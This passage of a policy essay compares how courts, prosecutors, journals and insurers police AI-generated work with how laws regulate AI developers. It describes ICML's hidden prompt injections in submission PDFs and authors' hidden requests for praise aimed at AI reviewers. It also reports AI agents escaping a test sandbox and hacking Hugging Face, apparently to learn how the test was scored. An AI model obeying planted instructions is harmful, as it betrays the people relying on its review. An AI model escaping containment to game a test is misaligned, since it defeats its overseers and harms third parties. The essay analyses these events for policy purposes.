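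Few fields have a test like Lean's, because it requires several conditions at once. People must agree precisely, in advance, on what counts as success. The document must contain everything needed for the check. Checking must be far easier than producing the work, and so mechanical that a person's judgement or reputation doesn't affect the result. Even in Lean, the first condition relied on experts who had read the definition, and a theorem about a new concept would need fresh human scrutiny.

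A legal citation meets these conditions only in part, because a person still has to read the case. DNA software meets them only in the laboratory, where staff know the right answer because they mixed the samples. In a real case, as Dutra testified, nobody can know how many people contributed DNA, so a court has to ask how closely the case resembles the tests. A police report does not meet them, because no computer can compare its sentences with what happened in the street.

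## Consistency across gatekeepers and how long their rules last

Few fields have a check as good as Lean's, so most gatekeepers have written rules of their own.

| Rule | What it tests | Who can change it | What a breach leads to | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts, expert evidence (Rule 702, *Frye*) | Reliability | National or state rulemakers, over years | Exclusion | Questions from the other side or the judge |
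| Courts, filings (Rule 11) | Reliability | National rulemakers, over years | Fine, struck filing, referral for discipline | Someone looks up the citations |
| Individual judges' standing orders | Mostly disclosure or verification, with a few origin bans | The judge, at any time | Sanctions | Mostly the filer's honesty |
| Prosecutors in King County and Connecticut | Origin | The office, at any time | Refusal of the report | Police contracts are visible, an officer's private chatbot is not |
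| Maricopa prosecutors' draft wording | Disclosure, with an assurance about the facts | The office, at any time | Unclear while it is a draft | The officer's honesty |
| Journals | Mostly disclosure | Editor or publisher | Rejection, retraction, finding of misconduct | Declarations, detectors, leftover AI text |
| arXiv's suspension rule | Unchecked AI output | arXiv | One-year suspension | Invented references, leftover notes from the model |
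| Insurers' exclusions | Origin | Each insurer, at renewal | Unpaid claim | Investigation after a claim |
| DNA software standard ASB 018 | Reliability | A committee, over years | Weaker evidence in court | Opposing experts |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a firm manages AI | International committees, over years | No certificate | An auditor |

One person or office can usually change an origin test or a disclosure rule, while committees mostly control reliability tests. A prosecutor can write an origin rule alone, in a single sentence, but a reliability test requires agreement on what to measure and how. As a result, many of the first rules to appear after ChatGPT are also the hardest to enforce.

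### Conflicts for a single user

A state trooper who patrols several counties may be allowed to use AI to write reports on drunk-driving stops in one county but have to write them by hand for stops in another.

Rules on AI can differ even within one court. Judge Nina Wang, a federal judge in Colorado, requires every filing to carry a certificate of "the use, or non-use" of generative AI, signed by everyone who helped draft the filing. In April 2026 she rejected a plaintiff's claim that this violated his right to free speech, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026). In the same court, Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell chose to publish guidance instead of an order. The rules differ more between other courts. The federal judges of western North Carolina require a certificate that AI did not help prepare the brief,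 according to Law360's summary of their order. Connecticut's state judges accept AI output if the filer has independently verified it, and threaten to end the case of anyone who has not, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

The Colorado certificate can also cause trouble with an insurer. Suppose a firm declares that AI helped draft a brief, the brief contains a mistake, and the client sues. If the firm's professional liability policy contains Berkley's broad exclusion, the insurer can use the certificate the firm signed and filed with the court as evidence that AI was involved. A lawyer who hid the AI use would be in a better position with the insurer. Nobody seems to have reported such a case yet, but neither rule prevents one.

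The rules researchers face on AI use vary by role, venue and field. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) compares several computer science conferences. AISTATS lets authors use AI but bars reviewers from using it, while COLM asks both to disclose substantive AI help. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, checked 111 venues in May 2026 and found that 58% of leading medical journals prohibited reviewers from using AI, compared with 21% of leading AI conferences.

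Even the word "AI" varies in meaning. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that many judges' orders treat "AI" and "generative AI" as the same thing. Such an order, read literally, might require a lawyer to disclose using a legal database that ranks search results with machine learning.

Still, outright bans are rare. The tracker in Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* tags 5 entries as prohibiting AI, 190 as requiring disclosure or verification and 479 as suggesting caution. The tracker mixes orders with rulings in individual cases, so these are not counts of judges. The proportion of bans is similar among journals, with 27 in the 3,585 policies that He and Bu found.

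Much of the agreement comes from copying. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure rules at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences, and 29 of the 35 borrowed closely from one of four professional societies. Twenty-one referred to the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Medical journals similarly draw on the ICMJE's recommendations, and insurers on Verisk's forms. Courts have no comparable template for AI, and the federal draft that might have become one for evidence has stalled.

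### Who gains and who pays

Authors and firms that face a strict rule can try another journal or insurer, but there is little direct evidence that they do so in response to AI rules. If authors were leaving strict journals, AI text should have grown faster at journals without a policy, but He and Bu found no significant difference. Their test was too noisy to rule out a small shift, and authors have little reason to avoid a rule that almost nobody enforces. arXiv and ICML would be better places to look, because an author who breaks their rules can lose a year's submissions or a paper. No one seems to have checked whether the people they punished went elsewhere.

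A vendor can adapt its product to different rules without relocating. Axon kept selling Draft One where it had not been refused. After California's SB 524, it offered draft retention to all customers but left the setting off by default, so departments under strict rules can turn it on while others use the product without it.

Reading all these rules burdens small users most. A solo lawyer who appears before ten judges a year, each with a different AI order that takes half an hour to read and follow, loses five hours. A firm of 200 lawyers can pay one person to handle the same ten orders for everyone, which takes a minute and a half per lawyer. Dominguez Braswell had already seen this problem with ordinary practice rules. When she asked local lawyers what made their work harder than necessary, they repeatedly mentioned overlapping standards, so she and her colleagues merged theirs into one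 set. She fears that AI orders will split them up again.

### The case for variety

In 2023 nobody knew which rules would work, and a single rule for every institution would have spread its mistakes to all of them. A university that trusted that year's AI detectors treated its own non-native English writers unfairly, but the harm did not extend to those at universities that had refused to buy a detector.

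Comparing venues with different rules can also show which rules work. Mohapatra and Pruthi found AI disclosures in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology, and in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. An earlier study by He and Bu found them in about 0.1% of journal papers. The fields and dates differ, and computer scientists may be more willing to admit using AI, but the gap is so wide that the venues' rules probably explain some of it. ICLR had threatened to reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use.

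In their disclosure statements, authors mostly reported using AI to polish text and edit code, but the 109 researchers whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed thought disclosure was more necessary when AI proposed hypotheses or generated synthetic data. Of the EMNLP statements, 98% lacked a declaration that the authors took responsibility for the AI-assisted work, as did 77% of the ICLR statements.

We can learn little from differences between rules unless someone records who adopted which rule, and when. He and Bu's study lacked the adoption dates. ICML planned its comparison in advance, and NeurIPS has designed another, in which some reviewers work unassisted and others can consult a language model with varying amounts of guidance. Senior reviewers then grade the reviews without knowing which group each came from.

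Courts could find out at almost no expense whether AI certificates reduce false citations. Federal courts commonly assign cases to judges at random, so where only some judges in a court require a certificate, the cases are already split into two comparable groups. Someone would only have to compare a sample of briefs from each.

### What brings a rule to an end

A better tool can remove the reason for a rule. King County's prosecutors said their refusal was provisional, and a low published error rate for Draft One would answer much of their objection.

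Better tools can also defeat the means of enforcement, and this may happen to the method ICML used. Agarwal and colleagues explain how the conference caught reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. The organisers added an instruction to the PDF of every submission, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so the odds of any given pair were below one in ten billion. This caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, and a person checked each review. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

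Most of the models tested obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But obeying text planted in a document is a security flaw, and developers are working to remove it. As they succeed, the trick will catch fewer people. It was already easy to avoid, and reviewers could read about it online for almost the whole review period.

Gatekeepers have also started using AI themselves. AAAI, another large AI conference, gave every main-track submission for 2026 one clearly labelled AI review. A conference that does this will find it harder to tell its human reviewers that AI has no place in the process, although it could still object to reviewers passing off a chatbot's opinion as their own. Fichtl and colleagues had three models review 50 ICLR submissions. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and two open models gave 7.9. GPT-5's rankings were somewhat similar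 to the humans' (a correlation of 0.62), but the open models' rankings were almost unrelated to the humans'. A conference that let such models decide without raising its pass mark would accept far more papers. Authors can also hide their own instructions asking an AI reviewer for praise, which AISTATS treats as misconduct.

Competitors and users also press gatekeepers to change their rules. *Science* dropped its ban partly because other organisations had changed theirs. ICML depends on unpaid reviewers, and its earlier policy resembled a complete ban. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys of past reviewers. In the second, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% a permissive rule. About 40% of respondents said that losing AI help with writing would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing. These shares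 are rough, because only 150 of 1,100 people answered the first survey and 74 of 500 the second. The organisers offered both rules and let people state a preference. One drawback is that the permissive rule lets reviewers polish their text with AI, so a detector that flags AI wording can't show that anyone broke it.

Judges have no competitors, so they tend to drop their rules when they decide the rules are not worth the trouble. Magistrate Judge Fuentes withdrew his order for that reason. The Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate for AI use, consulted lawyers and then dropped the idea. It has since punished false citations under its ordinary powers.

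A high volume of submissions usually leads gatekeepers to change a rule, not abolish it. arXiv's moderators could not read everything, so arXiv began to count submissions per author. Requiring a certificate does not reduce the number of filings. In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an Orlando judge starts from the fact that the court is one of the busiest in the country, but the order adds a page to every filing.

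Finally, a legislature can settle the matter. California requires police to disclose when they use AI to write reports and to save the drafts, whereas King County had refused such reports.

### Rules tightened in 2026

In recent news coverage, courts tighten more rules than they drop, though reporters are much more likely to cover a new order than the lapse of an old one. In October 2026 the Superior Court in Cherokee County, Georgia, began requiring disclosure of AI use in motions, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026). The order came after someone used AI to draft motions in a murder case and an assistant district attorney lost the right to appear before the Georgia Supreme Court.

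On November 30, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, barred lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI while arguing before her or during trial. Davis (2026) reports in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* that the judge had caught a lawyer answering her questions with a chatbot. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026), he had read replies from his phone to nearly every question, and she wrote that the new rule stated what the court "previously thought went without saying". Her rule is an origin test that a judge can enforce by watching the lawyers, at least until they start using chatbots through smart glasses.

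Other rules become outdated. The four societies that Mohapatra and Pruthi studied had each changed their AI policies one to four times since early 2023, mostly in minor ways, while the tools changed greatly. A rule may last because it is good or because nobody has reviewed it.

### Which tests survive better models

Looking up citations works however good the model is, but it finds fewer fakes as models improve. If the share of false citations fell from the 6.6% that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1 to 0.1%, a clerk checking eleven citations per brief would find a fake in about one brief in ninety. Automatic checking would still be worthwhile at that rate, but a clerk's time might be better spent checking whether the real cases support the argument.

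Reliability tests adapt best to general progress in AI, because they can separate better tools from worse ones without anyone rewriting the rule. But the tests need new evidence each time a vendor changes the model.

Origin tests that exist only because AI makes mistakes will look arbitrary once it makes fewer than people do, but those with another purpose can last. Rosenstengel wanted to hear whether the lawyer understood the case, which would be harder to tell if the lawyer had a perfect chatbot. The ACLU's worry that an AI draft contaminates an officer's memory would also remain if drafts were nearly always right, because the court would still need the officer's independent recollection when a draft was wrong.

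### The polygraph in court

For decades, American courts excluded polygraph results as a class, without examining each test. They relied on a 1923 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in the case of James Frye, whom a jury had convicted of murder. The trial judge had refused to let Frye's expert testify about a test said to detect lies through blood pressure. The appeals court upheld the refusal because specialists did not generally accept the method, and its reasoning became the *Frye* test.

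The modern polygraph records blood pressure, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In criminal investigations, the examiner usually compares reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to vague questions about past misdeeds that would make almost anyone uneasy. A stronger reaction to the questions about the crime counts as a sign of lying. But fear, anger and embarrassment produce the same changes as deception.

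Federal courts began to drop their automatic bans on polygraph evidence in 1989, when the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama gave up its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ban on Use of Polygraph Evidence Does Not Amount to Abridgement*. After *Daubert* replaced *Frye* in federal courts in 1993, other appeals courts also left the decision to trial judges. Most states kept the ban. Only New Mexico generally admitted polygraph evidence without requiring both sides to agree.

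The Supreme Court took up the question in the case of Edward Scheffer, an airman who had been an Air Force drug informant. An Air Force polygraph examiner found no sign of deception when he denied using drugs, but his urine test showed methamphetamine. At his court-martial he wanted to use the polygraph result in his defence. Military Rule of Evidence 707, which happens to have the same number as the draft federal rule on AI, forbade any mention of it, and he was convicted.

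In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials. Justice Thomas wrote that scientists were divided, since some studies put the accuracy of the common polygraph test at about 87% and others found it little better than a coin toss. He concluded that a blanket ban was reasonable because nobody could tell whether a particular examiner was right. He added that jurors might defer to the machine and that arguments over each test would prolong trials, but only three other justices joined those parts. The decision did not require courts to ban polygraphs, so those that had begun to admit them could continue.

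### The polygraph at work

By the late 1980s Americans took more than two million polygraph tests a year outside court, mostly to get or keep a job with a private employer, according to the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988). One witness calculated that at least 400,000 honest workers a year failed and suffered for it at work.

The committee calculated that a test that is right 95% of the time, far better than most scientists believed, would still label 47 honest people as liars in a group of 1,000. That figure is consistent with 50 of the 1,000 lying, in which case the test would also catch about 47 liars and half of its accusations would be false. For the same reason, a good AI detector accuses mostly innocent authors when few papers are AI-written.

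State laws varied. Twelve states and the District of Columbia stopped most private employers from requiring or requesting a test, ten let them request a test but not require one, and nine had no law on the subject. The remaining states licensed examiners or regulated the tests. Employers could get around a ban by crossing a state border. At the committee's hearing, a man who had applied for a sales job in Maryland said he had refused a test, as Maryland law allowed. The company told him it would assign him to a store in Virginia, where he would have to take one. He then took the test in Maryland from a Virginia examiner.

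Members of Congress introduced almost 50 bills on employers' use of lie detectors from 1973 onwards before one became law. The U.S. Congress' *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1988) barred most private employers from testing staff and applicants, with exceptions that included some theft investigations. It did not cover government employers. The bill passed partly because retailers, banks and railways backed a Senate version that banned screening tests but allowed regulated ones after a specific loss. Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, wrote that the Act eliminated 85% of existing tests. That looks like an estimate of how many tests the law covered, not a count taken afterwards. Applied to two million tests a year, it means about 1.7 million fewer.

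### What the courts' refusal achieved

The courts' ban on polygraph evidence kept a contested kind of evidence from most juries for three-quarters of a century, and it was easy to apply because judges didn't have to assess each examiner. It lasted partly because the polygraph hardly improved. The Senate committee noted that its basic technology had stayed essentially the same since the mid-1920s. AI tools change every few months, so a court that bans them as a class will have to ask much sooner whether the ban is out of date.

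The ban did not lead anyone to build a better lie detector, and it did not apply to employers, who can reject an applicant without a judge admitting the reason into evidence. By the time the statute passed, sixty-five years after *Frye*, lie detectors were more popular than ever. They might have been even more popular if courts had endorsed them, but nobody can measure that.

The government also kept using the polygraph. Scheffer took his test because the Air Force had asked him to, and the government then stopped him from relying on the result. Thomas answered that screening staff differs from convicting people and has less severe consequences.

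The polygraph also affected trials from outside the courtroom. According to the committee, many examiners cited confessions made during tests as proof that the machine worked, and one called it the best confession-getter "since the cattle-prod". A jury may never learn of the test, but it can usually hear a voluntary confession that followed it. Police could use AI in the same way. Even if a judge excludes a facial-recognition match from trial, police may already have used it to decide whom to arrest.

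## Comparison with regulation of AI developers

Congress had to pass a statute to stop most employers from using polygraph tests, and legislators have begun to write statutes for AI developers. Most of the AI laws are less than two years old, and there is little evidence of their effects.

### What developers must do now

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to firms that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

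Nobody could enforce these duties for the first year. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict access to a model.

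The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers only the developers of the largest models. The biggest of these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for these plans. A developer with a weak plan can therefore comply by publishing and following it, much as a firm with an unreliable chatbot can obtain an ISO 42001 certificate.

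The biggest developers must also send the state regular assessments of the risks from using their models internally, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 had stiffer fines than SB 53 and also covered models derived from the largest ones, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and should take effect on January 1, 2027.

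The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but members of Congress have drafted several that would override state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A later Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft seems to have become law.

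In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would write rules to suit itself.

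### What governments have enforced

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes earlier supervision as very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models.

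By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. As of early December, the Commission does not seem to have fined any general-purpose model provider.

California does not seem to have penalised anyone under SB 53 either. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law offers no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco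 news site.

States have relied more on older, general laws. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. By November at least eight states were suing the company over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults. Such lawsuits do not require an AI statute, but they come only after someone has allegedly been harmed, and courts may take years to decide them.

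### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The agents found a software flaw and escaped through it. About 1,200 of them found a message board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. They entered its servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Mission Local describes the aim as stealing the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated the attack, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

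A prosecutor can reject a police report because the police need the prosecutor to accept it. The agents needed nobody's acceptance to take what they took, so no gatekeeper had anything to refuse. The same is true when someone uses a cloned voice to trick a person into sending money, or when a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm. A court may see the evidence later, but refusing to admit it would not undo the harm.

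An insurer could have been a gatekeeper for OpenAI itself by refusing to cover the company unless it isolated its tests properly. But a developer that can afford its own losses does not have to buy insurance, and the insurer would have needed to understand the test environment better than OpenAI did.

SB 53 did not help much either. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but not during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, and the agents were being evaluated at the time.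 Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

Most of the public record therefore comes from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to let in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked.

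California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16 he sued. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance and that its safety promises were deceptive (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

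*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. Neither Boone nor Johnson mentions a claim under SB 53, which fits Snow's view that the break-in fell outside the law's reporting rules.

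### What developer rules miss

A developer can test whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent, because the answer matters regardless of who asks, but it cannot test whether a hurried police officer will notice that the model's output names a colleague who was never at the scene. Similarly, in *Ortiz*, only someone who knew the facts of the case could have spotted that the DNA might have come from six people.

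General-purpose models make this harder because one model drafts legal briefs, marketing copy and research papers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists bluntness among the drawbacks of intervening early in the chain from chip maker to user. If a legislature required every model to refuse requests for legal citations, invented cases would become rarer, but lawyers who check what the model gives them would lose a useful tool.

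Openly released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are another gap in the regulation of developers. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, change it or remove its safeguards. A law can require tests before release, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" and that many of these models come from overseas.

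Gatekeepers have an advantage over regulators of AI developers because their rules can apply whichever model someone used. Rule 11 applies to a false citation whether the lawyer used ChatGPT, a downloaded Chinese model or no AI at all. The AI Act can reach foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, but an anonymous modified copy has no provider to fine. SB 53 doesn't cover small models, which can also invent court cases.

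### The two approaches on the same measures

| Measure | Downstream gatekeepers | Laws on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Harms reached | False or unreliable material that someone must submit | Dangerous capabilities, poor security and, in some laws, risks from internal use |
| Speed | Days for a prosecutor's memo, years for a federal rule of evidence | Usually years, with later postponements |
| Expertise | Good knowledge of their own field, little of AI | Specialist staff, but few of them and limited access |
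| Who pays first | Users, deployers and the gatekeepers' own staff or volunteers | Developers and taxpayers |
| Enforcement | Frequent refusals, uneven detection | Large possible fines in the EU, none known under the general-purpose rules |
| Public accountability | Appeals from courts, elections for many prosecutors, little for journals | Legislatures and courts, though companies' reports are often confidential |
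| Evidence of effect | Some local effects, several null or uncertain results | No demonstrated reduction in harm |

Gatekeepers can act faster than regulators, but they don't always. King County's prosecutors needed only a memo to set their rule, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules will take effect more than six years after the Commission proposed the law in 2021. But if the US judiciary had published its deepfake rule in the summer of 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028, four months after the last of the EU's postponed deadlines. Speed depends more on how many people have to agree than on whether the rule applies to a developer or a document.

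Neither side has enough expertise. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies, which can hire the rest. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with a dozen writers, discloses that one has since moved to Anthropic and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Another writer went to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the state is gaining some expertise too.

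Curl and Rozenshtein also discuss the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Suppose Axon could spend $500,000 to build a feature that saves original drafts, while 1,000 police departments would each spend $2,000 a year on staff time to save them by hand. The departments would spend $2 million in the first year alone, so the duty should fall on Axon. The officer can most cheaply remove the absent colleague's name, because the officer was there and can delete it in seconds, while Axon could spend millions without learning who was at the scene.

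The same deterrence calculation applies to developers. Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue can gain $20 million by releasing a model before finishing the safety tests it has promised. Under California's SB 53, a single violation costs at most $1 million, so the company would come out $19 million ahead even if the state were certain to catch it. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $300 million, which deters the company if the chance of paying it is above about 7%. A regulator might count several violations, and a scandal would cost more than a fine, but California's cap is low for companies of this size.

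Public accountability is also mixed. Legislators answer to voters and publish their laws, but the public cannot use California's public records law to see the incident reports that developers file under SB 53. Judges usually exclude evidence in open court, giving reasons that the losing side can appeal. A journal may reject a paper without giving the author a hearing or an explanation.

There is limited evidence on gatekeepers, including the randomised trial of reviewers and He and Bu's finding that AI writing grew about as fast at journals with policies as at those without. There are no results yet for the laws on developers, but SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the EU's fining power for four months, so it is too early to tell whether they will work. The number of reported incidents would be a poor measure, because a stricter reporting law would uncover more of them and the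 total could rise even as developers became safer. A better test would have inspectors examine a random sample of test environments before and after a law takes effect.

SB 53 also has the more modest purpose of producing evidence for later laws. Ziosi et al. call the approach "trust but verify", because companies design their own safeguards and the state checks their claims. By that standard, the law started poorly, since the Hugging Face episode, the most important AI incident of the year, did not trigger a report. Ziosi et al. want California to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and OpenAI has also called for a stronger SB 53.

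### Regulating uses and building resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse belong mostly downstream of the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will use it for marketing or fraud. Email filters, banks' fraud checks and sceptical recipients have a better chance of stopping the fraud. Curl and Rozenshtein call this approach arming the sheep instead of defanging the wolves.

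Refusing AI outputs suits harms that society can detect and recover from. It also avoids concentrating the technology in a few licensed companies, and it still works when a dangerous model is already on thousands of private computers.

The main objection to resilience is that it relies on someone surviving the first failure. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own engineers, and the agents still got in through a flaw nobody knew about. Resilience also costs money, and the potential victims usually pay. The California Attorney General's Office complains in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI's experiments forced the public to bear the cost of protecting itself. Supporters could answer that the break-in caused no deaths and revealed weaknesses everyone can now fix, but a leaked pathogen would not offer the same opportunity.

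### Duties for developers when harm is irreversible

People who want to impose duties on AI developers argue that if the first disaster might kill thousands of people, waiting for evidence of harm is the wrong policy, even if most warnings turn out to be mistaken. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, told Mission Local that in national security "you don't wait for an attack" before planning a response.

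Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to keep a way to shut them down, and to undergo yearly outside audits. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Eight members of Congress from California had urged him to veto it, partly because they considered the risks "hypothetical".

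Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Perhaps it would have, since an auditor might have found the flaw in the test environment. But there is no way to check this, and the break-in caused neither mass deaths nor damage to infrastructure. It is better evidence that agents can escape from tests than that SB 1047 would have stopped them.

It is harder for opponents of regulation to call loss of control science fiction after this summer, but their other objections remain. Detailed duties written for today's models could be useless in two years. Large companies can afford compliance departments that smaller rivals cannot, which gives some support to Sacks's complaint. Strict rules for companies in California do little about a model that someone else releases openly.

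Gillian Hadfield, a law and AI scholar at Johns Hopkins, argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) against regulating only the uses of AI. She notes that governments regulate electricity itself as well as toasters and hospitals, because everything that runs on it depends on a stable supply. Nobody can list in advance what people will do with a general-purpose model. She also doubts that governments can regulate models they know almost nothing about, so she wants them to start with a register of models.

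Under that proposal, which Hadfield made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, a developer would confidentially tell the government each frontier model's size, what data it was trained on, and its test results, but would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, just as employers do for hiring someone without checking their right to work. If the government suspended a model's registration, buyers would have to stop using it.

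Hadfield's proposal would make every company that buys AI help enforce a duty on developers. It would reduce the need for inspectors and give foreign developers a reason to register. It would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were still inside OpenAI and had no buyer. Hadfield also leaves open how to treat a business that downloads an open model and runs it privately.

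### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets

Hadfield also proposed *regulatory markets* in a 2019 paper with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private companies to work out how to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these private regulators, which would compete on price and method. The government would check their results and could take away their licences.

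For example, a government might decide that agents under test must almost never reach an outside system. One private regulator might install its own monitoring software inside the laboratory, while another might send inspectors and run surprise drills. A developer would have to choose one of them. A regulator would lose its licence if the agents it supervised kept escaping.

The idea falls between the other two. Like an insurer, a private regulator could pay for expertise and change its methods quickly. Unlike an ordinary auditor, it would have to meet targets set by the government. Steam boiler insurers did something similar without a licence, but they had a financial reason to prevent explosions because they paid for the damage.

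The usual worry is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking outcomes. Such checks are reasonable for frequent failures, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, but much weaker for rare disasters, because a careless regulator and a careful one could both report none for ten years.

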